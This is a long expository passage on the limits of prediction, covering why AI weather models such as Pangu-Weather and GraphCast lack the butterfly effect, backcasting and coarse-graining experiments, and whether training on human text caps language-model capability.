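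In their first paper, Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors spoiled the large-scale weather within two weeks, a coarse model could not have followed the real atmosphere for a month from any starting state. They suggest that small-scale errors affect large weather patterns only weakly, and that most forecast error comes from large-scale errors in the starting state. If so, it may not matter that GraphCast lacks the rapid growth of tiny errors found in detailed physics models.

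The case for a limit no longer depends on the 1966 models, although the historical criticism is correct about where the number came from. Zhang and colleagues found similar error growth in two modern fine-grid models with different designs, and Judt obtained a similar limit with a third. All three models simulate the storm process that Lorenz's model lacked. Their agreement could still reflect shared flaws, but if more realistic models show faster error growth, as they have since the 1960s, the present estimates are too optimistic.

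The argument from GraphCast is weaker, and Vonich and Hakim now have doubts about it themselves. A well-chosen starting state can have the same effect as disturbances that nobody could have predicted, so finding one does not show that small errors are harmless.

Two weeks remains a reasonable estimate of how far ahead a single forecast can predict day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes, give or take several days. The limit is longer for the tropics, for averages over time and for probability forecasts, and much shorter for thunderstorms. To challenge the estimate convincingly, forecasts would have to start from a state chosen using only earlier observations, and show useful skill beyond two weeks on weather not used in any fitting.

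## What AI weather models gain by leaving out small and fast changes

In the detailed simulations behind the two-week estimate, the smallest errors grow fastest, so reducing them further soon stops extending the forecast. Meteorologists often call this the butterfly effect. AI weather models do not reproduce this effect, probably because their training data leave out most of the atmosphere's small and fast changes. That omission may also help explain why they now match or beat physics-based models on many standard scores.

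### The missing butterfly effect

In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started the AI model Pangu-Weather from states that differed by tiny amounts. Such differences grow very fast at first in physics-based models, but they did not in Pangu-Weather. Taken literally, this would mean that better measurements could extend a forecast without limit. When the differences were as large as the uncertainty in today's starting states, they grew in Pangu-Weather roughly as they do in physics-based models.

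*Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six AI models of different designs, including GraphCast. Selz and Craig reduced the real uncertainty in the starting state to a thousandth of its size. Some models then showed no rapid error growth, and in the others the rapid growth came from numerical noise in the computation and sometimes depended on the type of processor. Because model size and design made little difference, Selz and Craig suspect that the training data causes the models' failure to simulate the butterfly effect. Their experiments all began on one day in June 2021, so they cover only a small sample of weather.

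Leaving out small, fast changes does little harm to today's forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an earlier estimate that rapid small-scale growth becomes the main source of error only when starting errors fall to about 10% of their present size. When starting errors are larger than that, errors in large weather systems grow directly, and AI models reproduce this growth fairly well.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Each model produced 50 forecasts from the same June date. For features about 4,000 kilometres across or larger, the forecasts spread apart at a realistic rate. At about 400 kilometres, forecasts from three of the models already differed as much as they could at the start, so the test could not show whether small differences would have grown quickly. The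 fourth model, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with less than a tenth of the spread in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, and its spread remained smaller. Its coarse grid may be responsible, since 400 kilometres is close to the finest detail it can represent.

### Forecasting the past

An AI weather model learns from pairs of states, so a researcher can swap the input and the target. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on the same data, one in each pair to predict the next state and the other to predict the previous state, which they call backcasting.

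Physics suggests that backcasting should fail. When heat spreads through a material, a temperature ripple of wavenumber k fades as e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how easily heat spreads. Reversing time changes the sign of the exponent, so any error in the ripple grows as e^(κk²t), fastest for the finest ripples. Running Lorenz's chaotic 1963 equations backwards also makes errors grow faster, because the Lyapunov exponents change from 0.9, 0 and −14.6 to −0.9, 0 and 14.6. An error of a millionth reaches 1 in about 0.95 time units backwards, compared with about 15 forwards.

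With 24-hour steps on ERA5 data, the backcasts nevertheless stayed useful to 6.5 days into the past, while the forecasts stayed useful to 9.1 days into the future. (Useful again means an anomaly correlation of at least 0.6 for the 500-hectopascal height.) The forward range was 1.4 times the backward range. In a simplified climate model called PlaSim, the ratio was between 1.6 and 1.9, depending on the network and its step. The ERA5 ratio was larger in the tropics, at 1.53, than in the middle latitudes of either hemisphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues link this to the tropics' stronger heating and mixing, which are hard to undo.

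They give two reasons why backcasting is possible. First, the training data lack the small scales, where friction and mixing erase information fastest. Second, the network learns from examples which earlier state usually led to the present one, rather than running the equations in reverse, and those examples contain only states that the atmosphere really visits.

Suppose x decays according to dx/dt = −ax. Running this equation backwards makes any error grow exponentially. If x also receives steady random kicks, it fluctuates around zero with some variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between values an hour apart. The best estimates of the value one hour ahead and one hour ago are then both ρx, each with an average squared error of σ²(1 − ρ²). Data with missing variables resemble this random process more than the deterministic one, because the effects of the missing variables look like random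 kicks.

Under log loss, forecasting and backcasting have the same floor, or lowest achievable loss, when the statistics don't change over time. As in the Rule 30 experiments, the total entropy of an earlier state X and a later state Y equals both H(X) + H(Y|X) and H(Y) + H(X|Y). If the statistics don't change, H(X) equals H(Y), so H(Y|X) equals H(X|Y). The weather roughly meets this condition when averaged over a year. The shorter range of the backcasts may therefore come from the scoring, since the floors for squared error can differ, or from errors that the networks make and then amplify over repeated steps, rather than from a higher floor under log loss.

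### A system with every variable recorded

Nobody can add the missing variables to ERA5, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned to a simulated system that Lorenz introduced in 1996. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 32 fast variables attached to each slow one. With the constants they used, the equations are

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − ΣYⱼ

dYⱼ/dt = −100Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10Yⱼ + Xᵢ

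The sum in the first equation runs over the fast variables attached to Xᵢ. The terms −Xᵢ and −10Yⱼ damp the slow and fast variables, and the damping is ten times stronger for the fast ones.

The team trained 12 networks of the same design, half to predict forwards in time and half backwards. Some received and predicted only the slow variables, and others received and predicted all 264 variables. Each network's time step was 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the simulation's. All 12 trained on nine million examples with the same loss.

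The networks with the most complete data behaved most like the real system. Tiny errors grew explosively in their forecasts, and their backcasts blew up. But they were the worst at forecasting the slow variables. At 4.5 days ahead (taking one time unit as about five days of weather), the network with all the variables and the shortest step had about seven times the error of the network with only slow variables and the longest step.

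Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect, the successful backcasts and the accurate forecasts to coarse-graining, which removes small scales, fast changes or whole variables from the training data. In the full system, very small errors in the slow variables grow at a rate of about 22 per time unit. In the network trained on slow variables with the longest step, the rate is about 2.8. Over one day, which is a fifth of a time unit, a tiny error would grow about 80-fold in the full system but only about 1.75-fold in the network. The network still learns how the fast variables affect the slow ones on average, because the slow variables' record includes that effect.

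Coarse-graining may also help explain why AI models can forecast weather with so little training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from similar past weather would take 10^30 years of records, while AI models train on about 40 years. AI models need less data partly because neural networks learn a smooth rule and don't need a past state that closely matches the whole atmosphere. Coarse-graining probably helps too, because the rule they have to learn amplifies errors more slowly.

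### Why more complete data made the forecasts worse

These results don't contradict the rule that added inputs cannot raise the lowest achievable error, because that rule applies to the best possible predictor, while the experiment compares trained networks. The table gives the forecasting networks' typical error on the slow variables after a single step.

| Step length (in simulation steps) | Trained on slow variables | Trained on all variables |
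|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0056 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.29 |

A network that received all the variables could have matched the error in the middle column by ignoring the fast ones. The full state determines the next state exactly, so all of the error in the last column is reducible, apart from rounding. The networks in that column were already six to seven times worse after one step, before errors had time to build up.

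The training loss is a likely cause. It included all 264 variables, of which only 8 (3%) were slow, so a network could lower its loss much more by improving its forecasts of the fast ones. To test this, researchers could give a network all 264 variables but train it to predict only the slow ones. If its one-step error were lower than that of the network given only the slow variables, the extra inputs would be helping, as is possible in theory.

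Forecasting in repeated steps has a second disadvantage. A network that has learned the true dynamics also amplifies its own errors nearly as fast as those dynamics would. A single run then follows one possible future, while the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the futures consistent with the measurements. If a run is a random draw from those futures, its typical error is √2 times that of the average. Averaging many runs would remove this factor of about 1.4 but leave most of the sevenfold gap.

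### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a leading weather model made up of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally use the 24-hour network as much as possible and the others to fill in the remaining hours. When the team ran each network alone, useful forecasts lasted 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network.

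Tiny differences between starting states grew slowly with 24-hour steps but rapidly with 1-hour steps, first at small scales and then at larger ones, as in physics-based simulations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this rapid growth is the real butterfly effect. In physics-based models the fastest growth occurs where it is raining, but in the 1-hour network it did not always occur there. That network also produced too much small-scale variation and became unstable near the poles.

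All four networks start from the same kind of atmospheric state, and their forecasts for a given day, such as day five, have the same target. The best achievable forecast is therefore the same for all of them, so the floor on forecast error cannot explain the lost week. The difference comes from how the networks learned and how often they run.

A simpler explanation than coarse-graining is that more steps give a network more chances to make errors. The 1-hour network must run 24 times to forecast one day. If its errors are independent, their variances add, so each error must be about 4.9 (√24) times smaller than the 24-hour network's error to match it after a day. If the errors are all in the same direction, each must be 24 times smaller. As Selz and Craig point out, the shorter-step networks were less accurate, which is why Pangu-Weather uses them only to fill gaps.

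In the Lorenz experiments, adding the fast variables made forecasts much worse even when the step length, and so the number of steps, stayed the same. It also made errors grow rapidly in networks of identical design. Coarse-graining is therefore a convincing explanation for the missing butterfly effect. How much it contributes to Pangu-Weather's longer forecast range is less certain, because a longer step both leaves out fast changes and reduces the number of times the network runs. The two causes also reinforce each other, since fast dynamics amplify every new error.

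Most of the weather scaling laws use one-step loss, which can be a misleading measure of long-range accuracy. In the Lorenz system, the shortest time steps gave the smallest one-step errors but the worst long forecasts.

### Choosing a more predictable target

Forecasters can lower the minimum possible error by leaving unpredictable detail out of the target, but not by leaving it out of the inputs. There are several ways to remove this detail from the target.

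Training on squared error removes unpredictable detail from a forecast, because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster knows the shape of a wave in the air pressure but knows its position only to within a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. Averaging the wave over its possible positions multiplies its height by e^(−k²s²/2), where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. If s is 200 kilometres, the average keeps about 97% of the height of a wave 5,000 kilometres long, 45% at 1,000 kilometres and 4% at 500 kilometres.

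| Wavelength | Height remaining in the forecast |
|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 95% |
| 1,000 km | 45% |
| 400 km | 0.7% |

The forecast keeps large weather systems and blurs small ones almost completely. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this blurring does not explain the missing butterfly effect, contrary to what some researchers have suggested. Their networks trained on squared error showed rapid error growth when the data were complete, and even AI weather models that produce sharp forecasts lack this growth.

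Probabilistic forecasts avoid the blurring. Several of the newer models train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Buizza and Leutbecher also used to measure the forecast horizon. For a forecast made of many possible values and an outcome y, it can be written as

CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ average |x − x′|

where x and x′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The second term rewards spread, so a model has no reason to put every draw at the average. In the earlier example of a ball that rolls one metre left or right, always forecasting the midpoint scores 1. A forecast that gives each side probability 1/2 scores 1 − ½, or 0.5.

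A model can also learn which features to predict. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) turns both the input and the target into lists of numbers, called representations, and predicts the target's representation from the input's. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from video by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a clip instead of their pixels, so it can represent a tree swaying in the wind without forecasting the position of every leaf.

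A low JEPA loss doesn't by itself show that the model predicts anything useful. If the network gave every target the same representation, its predictions would be perfect but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. To help prevent this, a second network produces the target representations, and its weights slowly follow those of the first. Two JEPA losses are comparable only if the representations retain similar information, so researchers usually judge these models by their performance on other tasks.

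Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, applied the idea to forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Their model receives a week of daily averages for 79 variables and predicts the next week's representation, then uses that prediction to predict the week after that. A separate network converts the representations into temperature, rainfall and air pressure. Dong and Mengaldo compared the model with the European Centre's 101-member ensemble on 102 start dates between December 2023 and November 2025. The table shows the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal weekly temperature over land.

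| Forecast | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre, ensemble average | 0.349 | 0.244 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| S2S-JEPA | 0.289 | 0.251 | 0.238 | 0.230 |

S2S-JEPA was significantly better than the ensemble in weeks 5 and 6. Its probability forecasts also beat the ensemble's in those weeks for rainfall, but not for pressure. Its skill was still small, since a correlation of 0.23 corresponds to only about 5% of the variance.

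Dong and Mengaldo trained variants on the same data to find out where the skill came from. The next table gives the average correlation for temperature, pressure and rainfall.

| What the model predicts | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representations, one week at a time | 0.609 | 0.335 | 0.271 | 0.219 |
| Weather maps, one week at a time | 0.623 | 0.318 | 0.194 | 0.120 |
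| Representations, with a separate model for each week | 0.620 | 0.299 | 0.232 | 0.187 |

Predicting weather maps worked slightly better than predicting representations in the first week and much worse later. This supports using representations, but the comparison favours them because the map model had to predict all seven daily maps of each week, including day-to-day detail that nobody can forecast a month ahead. A model trained to predict only weekly averages would be a stronger baseline.

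The last row also shows that fewer steps are not always better, since predicting week 6 in one step did worse than taking six one-week steps. Dong and Mengaldo think this is partly because each separate model trains on only one lead time, while the step-by-step model learns from more varied examples.

### Very long runs and single long steps

Coarse data may also help AI models run for long periods. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for two simulated years each. FourCastNet's values began to grow without limit within about nine days, and several variables in GraphCast did so after nine months to a year. Four models, Aurora, SFNO, Pangu-Weather and DLESyM, did not show this growth, but Pangu-Weather's temperatures lost their seasonal cycle after about six months.

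The unstable models tended to add energy at small scales, which then spread to larger ones. Aurora and SFNO instead removed noise from their inputs. Aurora produced realistic weather even when it started from a picture of a cat. Starting from different random noise gave different weather, and the states were not copies of training examples. These runs show that a model can approximate the long-run distribution of weather, although they cannot predict the weather on a given day two years ahead.

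Some of this stability depends on outside information, such as the date. When Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora the weather of 1 January with the date of 1 June, its forecast moved to June conditions within days. They also trained four small versions of Aurora, each combining a fine or coarse grid with a 6-hour or 24-hour step. All four ran stably for four years, and the version with the coarse grid and 24-hour step had the most accurate seasonal cycle.

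In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the distribution of a weekly average four weeks ahead in one step instead of more than a hundred short ones. The real weather record contains too few independent examples to train such a model, so they used DLESyM to simulate about 15,000 years of weather and trained on about 11,000 of them. On further simulated weather, the model's CRPS at week 4 was 14% lower than that of a model trained on 40 simulated years.

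After further training on ERA5, the model did slightly worse than the European Centre's ensemble on real forecasts of week-4 temperature. A much simpler linear model, which described each temperature map as a combination of large-scale patterns, did better. It worked best with 50 patterns when trained on ERA5 alone, but adding the simulated data allowed it to use 350. All the methods improved only modestly on the long-run distribution, and mostly over the oceans and in the tropics.

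The simulated years contain no new observations, because DLESyM learned from reanalysis data, so they cannot reduce the lowest error that real forecasts can reach. They help another model get closer to that limit by giving it many more examples of slow changes.

### What is lost

S2S-JEPA is much worse than the European Centre's ensemble in the first three weeks of a forecast. Dong and Mengaldo suggest that it discards fine detail that is still useful at short range. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a town tomorrow would need that detail, though a farmer planning next month's irrigation may not.

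Extreme weather is another weak point. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which AI models did poorly on extremes stronger than any in their training data, and ask whether coarse-graining is part of the cause. In the ten-year runs by Lehmann and colleagues, Aurora and DLESyM made hot spells too mild, and no model consistently matched the real frequency of extremes.

Slow error growth can also make forecasts overconfident. To make DLESyM's errors after seven days match those of the European Centre's physics-based forecasts, Martin and colleagues had to start it with an error of 65 units in the 500-hectopascal geopotential. That is about three times the physics-based forecasts' error of 22 units at six hours. The forecasts in an ensemble that began with realistic errors would have stayed too close together and understated the risk of unlikely outcomes.

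AI models are poor tools for measuring the intrinsic limit of prediction. GraphCast followed real weather for a month from optimised starting states, but it is one of the models in which Selz and Craig found no physically consistent butterfly effect. A long forecast from such a model may reflect the smooth behaviour it learned rather than the predictability of the atmosphere.

Data on past weather can restore some of the lost information. Martin and colleagues gave their model four days of past weather to make up for detail lost in daily averaging. But past data cannot recover every missing variable. This is a particular concern for climate models because they must respond to conditions outside their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work in which simplified models with missing variables failed to reproduce how a system responds to external forcing, such as a change in heating.

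## Whether human text has a lower ceiling than physical data

AI weather models learn from measurements, while the most widely used AI systems learned first from human writing. Many people conclude that a language model can't become much more capable than the people who wrote its training text. The argument is that log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones, so a perfect model of human writing would write as people do, mistakes included.

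### The case for a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities, but doubt that it can produce superhuman ones in many important areas. They expect developers to run out of text good enough to improve a strong model. They also argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie beyond what people now understand, so existing text cannot contain them.

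Imitation also passes on false assumptions. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Silver and Sutton point out that people moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world.

They see a similar limit in human feedback, the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. If an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it, a model cannot learn that an odd-looking recipe tastes good. It could learn this if people ate the cake and reported how it tasted.

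Their remedy is experience, meaning data that an AI system generates by acting and seeing what happens. Experience differs from physical data such as recorded video, because a model trained on recordings cannot try anything out. It also doesn't have to be physical. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games or physical measurements.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues for physical data more directly. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) compared a language model's training text with what a child sees. The text comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and two million optic-nerve fibres carry about one byte per second each, so the child has taken in about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes of visual data. LeCun also asked why systems that pass the bar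 exam still can't clear a dinner table. Brown University (2026) reported that LeCun sees language models as essentially a dead end.

The byte count is weak evidence. By LeCun's figures, an Airbus A380 has 25,000 sensors that each take about 5,000 readings per second. At one byte per reading, the aircraft would match the child's total in 11 days of flying, but a model trained on its log would not learn what a four-year-old knows. Finzi and colleagues estimated that a model could learn more structure per token from text than from photographs or video.

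LeCun has a better argument that does not depend on the volume of data. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that nobody can predict everything in sensor data because of noise, randomness and partial measurement. A language model can give a probability to every word in a finite list, but nobody knows how to write down a useful distribution over all possible video frames. LeCun therefore wants models to predict abstract representations, as JEPA does. The ideal gas law similarly gives a gas's pressure without using the positions of its molecules.

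LeCun, a leading advocate of physical data, thinks much of its detail is not worth predicting. But he also said in the lecture that generative models built on tokens "simply do not work" for such data. That is too strong, because the image models that Henighan and colleagues trained to predict every pixel value still learned enough to classify objects.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

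Training rewards a language model for predicting exactly what people wrote, not for writing something equally good. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that this task can demand much more ability than the writers had. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to factor the product. If each prime has 300 digits, a model that cannot do this incurs a loss of close to 1,000 bits on the smaller one, even though the lowest possible loss is zero because the product determines the primes.

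Ordinary text contains many milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened that day. A model predicting such text has to work out, before reading them, facts that the writers observed directly. People also spend hours revising a passage that a model must predict one word at a time, with limited computation for each word.

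AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same general point. Suppose each medical record in a dataset lists a patient's symptoms and then the result of a biopsy. The doctor copied the result from a laboratory report, but a model would have to diagnose the patient to predict it. With enough records, the model could learn to diagnose better than any of the doctors. The records are text, but they work like a sensor log, and the floor for predicting the result depends on the illness and the recorded symptoms rather than on the doctors' skill.

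Text also leaves out steps that a reader has to infer. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that a model that can predict the murderer's name at the end of a murder mystery must have solved the crime from the clues. The mystery's writer may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues, without any detective work. Similarly, in the Rule 30 experiments with hidden cells, the data was quick to produce, but the computing power needed to predict it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

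A predictor with limited computing power may also learn concepts that the process behind the data does not use. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow one short rule. The rule produces small patterns called gliders that travel across the grid and collide. A predictor that could not run the rule for thousands of steps would do better by learning the types of pattern, their speeds and the results of their collisions. These facts take longer to describe than the rule. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they found a similar result in experiments with Rule 54.

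None of this gives text an advantage over physical data. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that, in the limit, predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in a human eye is just as hard as predicting text. Yudkowsky agreed, and explained that he wrote the post only to answer the claim that a model trained to imitate people cannot become smarter than they are.

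Other comments question whether real models can come close to such perfect prediction. The loss gives only a weak incentive to solve hard problems. Suppose a mystery novel is 130,000 tokens long and has eight equally likely suspects. The Chinchilla fit puts the minimum loss at 1.69 nats per token, or about 317,000 bits for the whole book. Solving the crime saves 3 bits, about one part in 100,000. A model might still learn to do it because the same kind of reasoning helps with many other texts, but such a small saving does not guarantee it.

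A model may also have an ability that its output does not show. If the writer of a passage often makes arithmetic mistakes, the most accurate prediction of the text that follows contains mistakes too. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing a character less intelligent than she is. Getting the model to use its full ability then takes a well-chosen prompt or further training.

Language models surpassed people at next-word prediction long before they matched people at most other tasks. According to the comment about the human eye, people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 did, but Yudkowsky wrote in the same year that GPT-4 was still less smart than a human in many ways. Human performance is therefore not a ceiling on text prediction, but exceeding it does not make a model superhuman in general.

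### Models that outperform their sources

Chess allows a direct test because ratings measure skill. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) first proves that a model cannot outperform the best player in its training data through exact imitation alone. If several players contribute equally to the data and the model learns the average of their move probabilities, its expected score in any position is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest score in the group.

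A model can do better if it samples at a low temperature. This means raising each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and 30% choose each of two bad ones. A model that imitates them exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it plays that move 90% of the time, because the most popular move gets nearly all the probability, much as it would win a vote.

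Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on records of online games, using only players rated below a certain limit. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A player rated 500 points above an opponent normally takes about 95% of the points in their games. But a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues link this to diversity, since a vote helps only if players make different mistakes.

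If players share a mistake, the vote leads the model to make it more often than they do. When 60% of them choose the same bad move and 40% choose the best one, lowering the temperature to 0.1 cuts the model's chance of playing the best move from 40% to under 2%.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this more precisely with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, then trained the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it did little better than a single expert.

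Shared mistakes matter less if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each give correct answers 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the text exactly is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the time in each field. Each expert is right only half the time across the two fields. The model doesn't need a low temperature to do better than either expert here, because the earlier proof applies only when all experts contribute equally to every topic. Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that required joining two facts when no single expert knew both.

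The mathematics of errors in human text is much the same as for noisy instruments. Independent mistakes can cancel, as the errors in the noisy photographs did in *Noise2Noise*. A misconception that every writer shares is like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

These experiments show that a model can outperform every individual it learned from, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that human text limits a model to human performance. They do not show that imitation alone leads to discoveries, because the right answers were either already in the training data or followed from two facts that were.

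### What the mathematics results can show

Mathematics is a good place to look for discoveries, because a computer can check a proof however it was found. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. By late 2026, AI systems had solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve for decades.

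These results show that a system that starts from human text can exceed the human level, but not how much of its ability came from predicting that text. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) note in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that the most capable language models no longer train on text alone. Reinforcement learning with a proof checker rewards any correct proof, including ones that no person would write. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs of its own for every human proof it started with. Systems can also make many attempts at a problem and keep the one that works.

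To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to give a model trained only to predict text the same number of attempts at the same problems as a model that also had reinforcement learning. If the text-only model also proved new theorems, the claim that human ability sets the ceiling would be wrong even in its narrowest form. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that this question was academic by 2024 because developers were already adding other kinds of training. The answer still affects which data a developer should collect.

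The results also show that a system can go beyond its human sources without physical data, since a proof checker has no sensors. Silver and Sutton list theorems, along with technologies and scientific breakthroughs, as things that existing human data cannot contain, but a theorem follows from axioms that are already written down. Finzi and colleagues point out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information.

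Reasoning about existing text cannot produce the mass of an undiscovered particle if nobody has measured it, no known theory fixes it and no existing evidence depends on it. This limit comes from the missing measurement rather than from the writers' intelligence. An archive of sensor data that did not cover the particle would have the same gap.

### What the floors consist of

Much of the floor for text comes from things the writer knew and the reader does not. Cheng and Cotterell study a related problem, how well anyone can recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone. Let M be the meaning, U the words and C the context, such as who is speaking and where. Then

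H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the words. H(M|U,C) is the part that remains even for a listener who knows the context, and I(M;C|U) is the part the context would resolve. In an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" and the other workers understand it as a request to bring one, but a person who saw only the word could not be sure it meant that.

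Cheng and Cotterell turn this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If there are n possible meanings, the probability p of choosing the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p))/log₂(n − 1)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With five possible meanings and 1.5 bits of remaining uncertainty, nobody can be right more than 69% of the time. If knowing the context cuts the uncertainty to 0.2 bits, the limit rises to 98%. The limit holds however much text a model has trained on, because it depends only on what the words reveal.

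This limits recovering meaning, not predicting the next word. The limit is less severe for a model in use, which can read the whole conversation, look at a picture or ask what the speaker meant. Each supplies some of the context, as an extra sensor would.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) distinguishes missing context that somebody could supply from subjective matters that have no fixed answer. A formal proof has neither problem, because the question determines whether an answer is correct. A factual question may be unclear, but more information can settle it. Creative writing depends on taste, so some uncertainty about the right output would always remain.

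As evidence, Majumdar compares the top scores on published tests of language models. On most of the writing tests, the best models' scores were close together and well below the maximum. On the mathematics tests where the best scores were close together, they were also nearly perfect. These results fit the theory but do not measure the limits, because models with similar designs and training can all stop at the same score even when a better one is possible, as the jet taggers did.

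Subjective choices are also less of a barrier to prediction than they seem, because the writer of an existing text has already chosen a particular word. Yudkowsky imagines someone making up a string of nonsense words that ends in "mongo". A predictor that treats the last word as five random letters has a loss of 23.5 bits. One that uses everything the person has posted to give "mongo" a probability of 20% has a loss of 2.3 bits. The person's habits and passing thoughts are unobserved state, like the variables missing from a weather record.

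| Source of the floor | In text | In physical measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved state | What the writer knew, wanted and saw | Variables that no instrument recorded |
| Noise in the target | Typing errors and arbitrary choices between equivalent wordings | Sensor errors and digits below the noise |
| Chaos | Unpredictable events that the text reports | Growth of small errors in the measured state |

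The limits on predicting text and physical data overlap heavily, but they differ in practice. A language model receives the earlier words exactly as they appear in the document, while a weather model receives an uncertain estimate of the atmosphere. Noise in the writing can still make the writer's meaning unclear.

The noise is also harder to measure in text. Researchers can estimate a thermometer's noise by comparing its readings with those of a second thermometer at the same temperature, but they can't have a writer repeat a paragraph without the first attempt affecting the second. They could ask many people to continue the same passage, but the answers would differ partly because the people do. A model with data on each writer could predict some of these differences, just as a model fitted to one person's brain recordings can predict responses that look like noise across a group.

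### Why the floors do not rank the data

Neither floor shows how capable a model can become. The fitted floors were roughly 1.7 nats per token for one collection of text and 1 nat per token for compressed video, but a text token and a video token represent different things. Adding a random ten-digit number to every page of a text collection would raise the floor by 23 nats per page without changing how informative the rest of the text is.

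Finzi and colleagues point out that two models with the same loss can differ greatly on new tasks. They examined an earlier experiment in which a method called Adaptive Data Optimization chose training text for 1.3-billion-parameter models, favouring the kinds of text on which the loss was falling fastest. These models did better on other tasks than models trained on an ordinary mixture, and Finzi and colleagues estimate that they had also learned more structure.

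So far, the practical evidence favours text. Finzi and colleagues cite work in which training on language helped with controlling robots, proving theorems and forecasting time series, and note that training on images or video does not usually bring such broad gains. This may reflect current methods more than the data. Text is a summary of what people found worth recording, while a model trained on video must find the important parts among millions of unpredictable details. A method that found those parts well could change the comparison.

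### Human limits in physical data

Many physical datasets depend on human theories, even though physical data have no author. For example, Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the physics-based model behind ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, uses simplified formulas for smaller processes and leaves out some variables.

The random walk from the discussion of sensor noise shows how a mistake in such a model gets into the record. With a sensor variance of 1, the filter's estimate gives a weight of 0.62 to each new reading and 0.38 to the forecast. Suppose the forecast wrongly adds an amount b at every step. The error e in the estimate then settles where

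e = 0.38(e + b)

which gives e = 0.62b. If the sensor variance is 100, the reading has a weight of only 0.095, and the lasting error is 9.5b. A reconstruction of the weather likewise depends most on the human-built model where observations are poor or scarce. An AI model trained on it would learn the error as if it were real, and a test against the same reconstruction would not reveal the problem.

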